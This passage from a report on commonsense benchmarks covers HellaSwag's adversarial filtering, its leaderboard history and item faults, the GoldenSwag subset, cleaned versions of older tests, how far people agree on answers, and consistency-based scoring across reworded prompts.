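The comparison is approximate because the "before" scores come from a random split of the data and the "after" scores from the final test set. For the captions, the workers' checks made the test much easier for both people and BERT, which suggests that many of the endings BERT had chosen, though marked wrong, were reasonable. Scores on the WikiHow items changed little.

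The human score, like the one for Cosmos QA, comes from a majority vote. Five workers voted on each of the 400 sampled items, and the margin of error is about two points.

BERT-Large scored highest of the models tested, although it had been used to filter the dataset. GPT scored 41.7%, and the model that had reached 59% on SWAG scored 33.3%. This differs from MCScript2.0, where the filter model's score fell far more than the others'. But the choice of filter still affected scores. When the researchers filtered the WikiHow items with a smaller BERT instead, BERT-Large scored 63%.

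Training on SWAG helped BERT-Large little on HellaSwag. It scored 34.6% overall and only 28% on the WikiHow items, a kind of text that SWAG does not contain. If BERT had learned general common sense from SWAG, it should have scored higher.

### How quickly the gap closed

Zellers and colleagues estimated how much computing it would take to match people on HellaSwag by plotting existing models' scores against the computing used to pretrain them and extending the line. Assuming no improvement in methods, they estimated a billion hours on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years.

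The leaderboard that Zellers and colleagues kept shows what happened next. These are test scores in percent, and those from 2019 and 2020 are now of historical interest only:

| System | Date | All items | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | May 2019 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 45.0 |
| Grover-Mega | July 2019 | 75.4 | 64.8 | 81.2 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 85.2 | 74.6 | 90.9 |
| ALUM | March 2020 | 85.6 | 77.1 | 90.1 |
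| GPT-4 base | March 2023 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 98.0 |
| People | May 2019 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |

RoBERTa closed nearly four fifths of the gap in about two months. The estimate had assumed that methods would not improve and was based on a few models that all scored below 50%.

GPT-4 nearly matched people on HellaSwag with only ten worked examples and no training on the dataset. It scored higher than people on the WikiHow items and lower on the caption items. Half of the test items come from activities or topics that do not appear in the training set. BERT-Large scored 4.7 points lower on these items than on the familiar ones, while GPT-4 scored 0.9 points higher.

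Zellers and colleagues stopped accepting HellaSwag submissions in November 2024, noting that most people had always used the validation set. Scores on that set are now so high that HellaSwag can no longer separate strong models. *Task Compass* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported 96.1% for a model with 567 million parameters, trained on HellaSwag and related tests, and *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) gives a score of 95.5%.

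HellaSwag still separates small models. *Think Twice* (2026) lists scores of about 67% to 81% for small base models, which have had pretraining but no further training to follow instructions.

Scores for such models also depend on how researchers turn a model's probabilities into a choice. One method adds up the log probability of each token yₜ in an ending, given the text before it. Another divides this total by the ending's length in bytes, B:

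total = Σ log P(yₜ | x₍<ₜ₎)

normalised = total ÷ B

Without normalisation, each extra token lowers an ending's total score, which favours short endings. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), one model scored 44.2% without normalisation and 57.8% with it, a 13.6-point difference due entirely to the scoring method.

### Errors in the items

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) examined whether HellaSwag measures common sense at all. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, look for faults in the 10,042 validation items:

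| Fault | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical context | 4,065 | 40.5% |
| Grammar error in a wrong ending | 3,953 | 39.4% |
| Another ending as good as the correct one | 2,121 | 21.1% |
| Nonsensical or ungrammatical correct ending | 711 | 7.1% |
| All endings nonsensical | 409 | 4.1% |
| Claude preferred a different ending | 370 | 3.7% |

Many items have more than one fault, and the faults have different effects. A typo in the context may do no harm, but a grammar error in a wrong ending helps a model rule that ending out without knowledge of the world. If two endings are equally good, choosing between them is partly luck. In one item about removing shingles, for example, a man is sitting on a roof. In the correct ending he starts pulling up roofing, but in one of the wrong endings he is ripping tiles off.

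These counts depend on Claude's judgement and its instructions. In one of the worked examples in the instructions, about a triple jump, a video ending with closing captions is rated just as plausible as the labelled answer, in which the video ends with the athlete smacking the ground. This example may have made Claude quick to call endings equally good.

Claude disagreed with the answer key on 370 questions, so a model that always agreed with Claude would score 96.3%, close to where the best scores have levelled off. Some of those disagreements may be Claude's mistakes, but a model that scored a point or two below 100% would not necessarily lack common sense.

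The length of the endings also gives some answers away. In half of the items, the shortest ending is at least 17% shorter than the longest. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, chose correctly 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it was not.

### Removing the context

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), an earlier study, had already found that models could do well on HellaSwag from the endings alone. Given only the answer choices from several multiple-choice tests, language models were most accurate on HellaSwag, where LLaMA reached 58.5%. HellaSwag was also the only one of these tests in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

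*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* went further and compared each model's choices with and without the context. The researchers tested eight models with one to two billion parameters and two with 32 billion. They scored all ten by the probability of each ending, and also had the two larger ones read the four endings and write the number of the best. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same when the context was missing. The table gives some of the results in percent, with the accuracies added up from the paper's rounded figures:

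| Model | Accuracy with context | Accuracy without | Same choice | Correct only with context | Correct only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 46 | 37 | 71 | 14 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 69 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, by probability | 84 | 62 | 71 | 24 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, written answer | 92 | 70 | 70 | 25 | 3 |
| OLMo 2 32B, by probability | 87 | 65 | 74 | 23 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 32B, written answer | 86 | 50 | 50 | 41 | 5 |

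If a model chooses the same correct ending with and without the context, the item can be answered from its endings alone, and a correct answer to it is poor evidence of commonsense inference. But the researchers go too far when they infer that for most items the context contains nothing further that the model uses. The model may still have used the context when it was there. A person who recognised the only sensible ending at once would also give the same answer both ways.

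The last two columns show that models do use the context. Llama 3.2 1B answered 19% of items correctly only when given the context and 4% correctly only without it, and the difference was wider for the larger models.

The 68% also depends on the model's ability and how it answers, not just on faults in the items. If a model got every item right with the context, its share of unchanged choices would equal its accuracy without the context, so a model that was better at spotting odd endings would have a higher share. On the same items, OLMo 2 kept 74% of its choices when the researchers compared probabilities and 50% when it wrote its answer.

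The researchers also replaced the context with "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin-like filler text. On average, the eight smaller models made the same choice as with the real context on 64% of items, compared with 70% when there was no context. Pythia answered 10% of the items correctly with the filler but incorrectly with the real context. The researchers suggest that the filler makes the choices more random, which gives a weak model more chances to guess correctly.

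Without the context, all ten models answered the same 18% of the items correctly, and at least seven answered 39% correctly. On a quarter of the items, every model chose a wrong ending. Ten models guessing independently at random would all be wrong on only about 6%, so the endings of these items tend to mislead models that lack the context, as adversarial filtering was meant to ensure.

### Could the models have seen the endings?

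The correct WikiHow endings, like the missing names in ReCoRD, come from public web pages, so a model pretrained on those pages might favour the correct endings even without seeing the context.

The researchers doubt that contamination is the main reason for the unchanged choices, because models often repeat wrong choices too, and memorising the correct ending cannot explain those. This argument is good for the small models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, which made the same wrong choice both ways on 26% of items. It is weaker for the 32-billion-parameter models, which did so on only 3% to 12% of items, so nearly all their unchanged choices were correct.

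### The corrected subset

The researchers then removed items with any of the faults that Claude had identified, six items with toxic content, items whose endings differed too much in length, and items that at least seven of the ten models had answered correctly without the context. They released the remaining 1,525 items, 15.2% of the validation set, as GoldenSwag.

Smaller models scored lower on GoldenSwag than on the full set, while larger models scored higher. One explanation is that errors and ambiguous endings had lowered the larger models' scores on the full set, while items that were easy to answer without the context had raised the smaller models' scores.

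Without the context, the smaller models did worse than random guessing on GoldenSwag, partly because the researchers had removed the items that these models could answer from the endings alone. The researchers also discarded items whose answers Claude disputed, which favours models that rate endings as Claude does.

GoldenSwag keeps only 27 of the about 3,200 video-caption items in HellaSwag's validation set, and its other 1,498 items come from WikiHow. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) had used only the caption items, to make its results comparable with SWAG, and described HellaSwag as the higher-quality test. GoldenSwag has cleaner language than the full set, but nearly all of its correct endings are on public web pages that a model may have processed in pretraining.

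## Wrong answer keys and inconsistent answers on easy questions

The best models have passed the human score on ReCoRD and come within two points of it on HellaSwag and Cosmos QA. A model that scores 96% gets one question in 25 wrong, and the score doesn't show why. The answer key may be wrong, people may disagree about the answer, or the model may have missed an easy question. Developers usually stop using a test at this stage and attribute the remaining errors to faulty questions.

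### Cleaning fifteen old tests

Vendrow et al. (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked how far that explanation holds. They took questions from fifteen older tests on which models already did well. Most of the tests were about mathematics or logic, but one was the Winograd Schema Challenge and three covered reading comprehension: DROP, SQuAD2.0 and HotPotQA. SQuAD2.0 is SQuAD with added questions whose answers are not in the passage, and HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

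The researchers gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. If only the answer key was wrong, they corrected it. If the question contradicted itself, had several reasonable answers or lacked necessary information, they removed it. The last column of the table shows the error rate on the cleaned questions, averaged over the 24 models and settings they tested.

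| Test | Questions checked | Thrown out | Key corrected | Share of model errors caused by the test | Errors after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% | 1.3% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% | 6.0% |
| DROP | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% | 3.1% |
| Winograd schemas | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% | 7.7% |

On the reading tests, flawed questions and wrong answer keys explained most of the models' errors, as is usually assumed. The average model missed 56 of the 250 original SQuAD2.0 questions, but only 10 of the 164 that remained after cleaning. Vendrow and colleagues write that up to 30% of the reading questions had problems, though their counts for SQuAD2.0 come to 36%.

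Many of the faulty questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every correct answer. Others came from how SQuAD2.0's unanswerable questions were written. For example, a worker turned a sensible question into "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by replacing "is" with "isn't".

These error rates probably don't apply to MCScript2.0, Cosmos QA or HellaSwag, where the system picks from a few given answers and nobody has to list the acceptable ones. The Winograd schemas are closer to them in form, and there 90% of the errors were the models' own, so wrong answer keys don't explain most of them.

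The counts of bad questions are minimums, as Vendrow and colleagues point out, because they read only the questions that at least one model got wrong. If every model agreed with a wrong key, the key stayed in place and the models' answers are still marked correct.

### Mistakes on clear questions

One of the schemas that most models got wrong is about someone who couldn't find a spoon and stirred their coffee with a pen. This was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Asked what "it" refers to, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all chose the pen. Pens normally contain ink, which probably misled them. To get the correct answer, the coffee, the reader has to infer that the pen leaked into it.

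A second kind of mistake concerned the order of events, which also caused trouble on MCScript2.0. When a question named two events from a passage and asked which happened second, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Small almost always gave the first. Vendrow and colleagues generated more questions of this form, and each of the three models got over 85% of them wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In one case Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly concluded that the Russians had blocked Azov before the Treaty of Constantinople, but still answered with the blockade when asked for the later event. Other models had no difficulty with these questions.

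These models all date from January 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date. Even then, the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, missed only 3 of the 195 cleaned schemas. The finding that a model's last few errors can follow a pattern still matters, because a researcher who assumed they were all noise would miss the pattern.

### How far people agree

Cleaning a test in this way assumes that a well-written question has one right answer. For commonsense questions, that depends on how much people agree, and several studies have found that they agree less than a single answer key implies.

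Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, had 117 people respond to 30 items from each of nine tests, most of them about social or moral judgement. On average, people's responses matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. On Social IQa they matched 68% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The participants rated every option on a sliding scale instead of choosing one, which may have lowered the match. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* used 5,000 ratings of how plausible the answer choices were for 250 questions. For over 20% of the questions, the choice that people rated most plausible was not the official answer.

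In 2024, Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania asked more generally how much common sense people share. They had 2,046 people rate 4,407 statements, and defined "pq common sense" as the fraction q of statements that a fraction p of people all share. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in National Affairs' *Who Knows*, only small groups of people agree on more than a small part of the list.

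The definition is strict because everyone in the group has to agree on every statement. Even if 90% of people accept each of ten statements, only 35% would accept all ten (0.9¹⁰), assuming that rejecting one statement is independent of rejecting another.

### Scoring a statement by agreement

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the same ratings to compare people with 35 language models. People had answered two questions about each statement: whether they agreed with it, and whether they thought most other people would. Nguyen and colleagues combine the answers into a score for the statement:

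consensus = 2 × |d − 0.5|

score = √(consensus × awareness)

Here d is the share of people who agree with the statement, and awareness is the share who correctly predict what the majority thinks. Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 predicted that most people would. Consensus is 0.73, awareness is 0.95, and the score is 0.83. For the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 people agreed, so consensus is 0.14.

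To find out how stable these scores are, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and scored every statement within each half. The correlation between the halves averaged 0.60, where 1 would mean that both halves ranked the statements identically. Some of the shortfall is due to chance, because each half supplied only about eleven ratings per statement. The researchers also scored the models, treating each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would answer "yes". The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43.

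They also treated each model as one more survey respondent and measured how often it agreed with the human majority and how often it correctly predicted the majority's answer. Twenty-five of the 35 models did worse than the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, did better than 64.5% of people. These results are a weak guide to current models, because most of the models tested are several generations old and the prompts made them begin with "yes" or "no" before they could reason. The results do show that people vary too, which a single figure for "human performance" leaves out.

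### One answer key for many readers

A test that accepts only one answer per question treats disagreement as error. How much this matters depends on the question. People agreed more about facts than opinions, more about the physical world than the social one, and more about literal statements than figures of speech. Nearly a third of the 4,407 statements were aphorisms or came from political campaign emails. People are likely to differ on these, and much more likely to agree that drinks on a camping trip go in the cooler.

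Most disputed items had also been removed from the reading tests. A single answer key is reasonable for the remaining items, but the score then covers only the part of common sense that hardly anyone disputes. A single key is harder to justify for the Cosmos QA questions about motives and reactions, because people agree less on such social matters.

Disagreement can also make a model look better than people. Bowman and Dahl explain that a model can learn from the training questions which answer workers usually give, while a person in the human baseline gives their own view. Suppose 60% of people choose A, the rest choose B, and the key is A. A person picked at random matches the key 60% of the time, while a model that has learned to predict the majority's answer matches it every time. The model scores higher without understanding the text any better than the people who chose B. This could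 happen most easily on MCScript2.0, where the key is the answer that workers gave most often.

### Getting it right every time

Even when the answer key has no errors, one answer per question doesn't show whether the model would get the question right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 prompts that are easy for people, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill but change names, the order of clauses or details of a picture. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

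The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If c of the six answers to a prompt are correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. The family's score is the product of this figure over its four prompts. A model that answers a prompt correctly five times out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83% on it, but the formula gives 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Even if the model never misses on the other three prompts, its score for the family is 33%.

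The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Probability theory predicts a fall of this sort. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five tries in a row right with a probability of 0.97⁵, or about 86%. For 16 tries, the probability is about 61%. The five best models coincidentally also reached 86%, but over 16 tries, so they were far more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent.

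A model's errors are not independent, because it tends to fail the same prompt again. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries and got 97.5% of prompts right on all four tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have got only 91.5% of prompts right all four times. Nearly all of its mistakes were therefore on a few prompts that it kept getting wrong, and the researchers learned little from repeating a question.

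Rewording the questions was more informative. For the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A model that could not do the task at all should have failed those three as well. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the ability these tasks need but do not apply it every time.

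### What the text questions add

73% of the wrong answers came from mistakes in perceiving an image, such as miscounting objects, rather than from reading. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure for the 57 families without images, and between 64% and 89% for the families with images.

Only nine of the 18 families in the "Reasoning & Language" group, the part closest to commonsense inference, are about everyday physical facts, cause and effect, or implied meaning. Three models shared the highest strict score on the whole group, 88.9%. That is 16 out of 18, so each of them probably failed two families completely and passed the rest. Passing one or two more or fewer families would change the score by several points, so the score can't be used to rank the leading models on common sense.

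One kind of error is relevant to the reading tests. A language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and found that 8% of them answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. For example, the tested model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle when the prompt had changed a key condition. This resembles the mistake about the pen and the ink, in which the usual association overrode what the sentence described.

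The 86% comes from questions harder than those people normally ask. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a panel from mid-2026 got it wrong, although 16 of the 18 models in the final comparison came out later. There is also no comparable human figure, because nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question again. Four people each answered the original prompt of every family once, and 90.8% of their answers were right, below the best models' score on a single try.

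Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes in the answer key. One wrongly keyed prompt out of 544 lowers a model's ordinary accuracy by about 0.2 points, but it lowers the strict score by 0.7 points because it makes a whole family unpassable. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to review the answers marked wrong, and it classified 3% of them as correct or defensible. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few errors on the other three prompts. This pattern could indicate a faulty item, but the item had passed a manual check.

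### Consistency on a two-choice test

The published scores on MCScript2.0, ReCoRD, Cosmos QA and HellaSwag credit each question separately, without requiring a model to get close variants right too. Such a requirement would help most on MCScript2.0, where a guess is right half the time. A model that knew 94% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 97%. If it had to get four versions of each question right and guessed afresh each time, it would get all four right on only one in 16 of the questions it guessed, and its score would fall to 94.4%.

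Testing whether a model answers reworded questions consistently would not identify one that always picks the typical answer, because that answer stays correct however the question is worded. Identifying such a model would require some variants that change the story so that the typical answer is wrong. For example, in a story about pumping up a tyre, the pump could break several times before the tyre is full.
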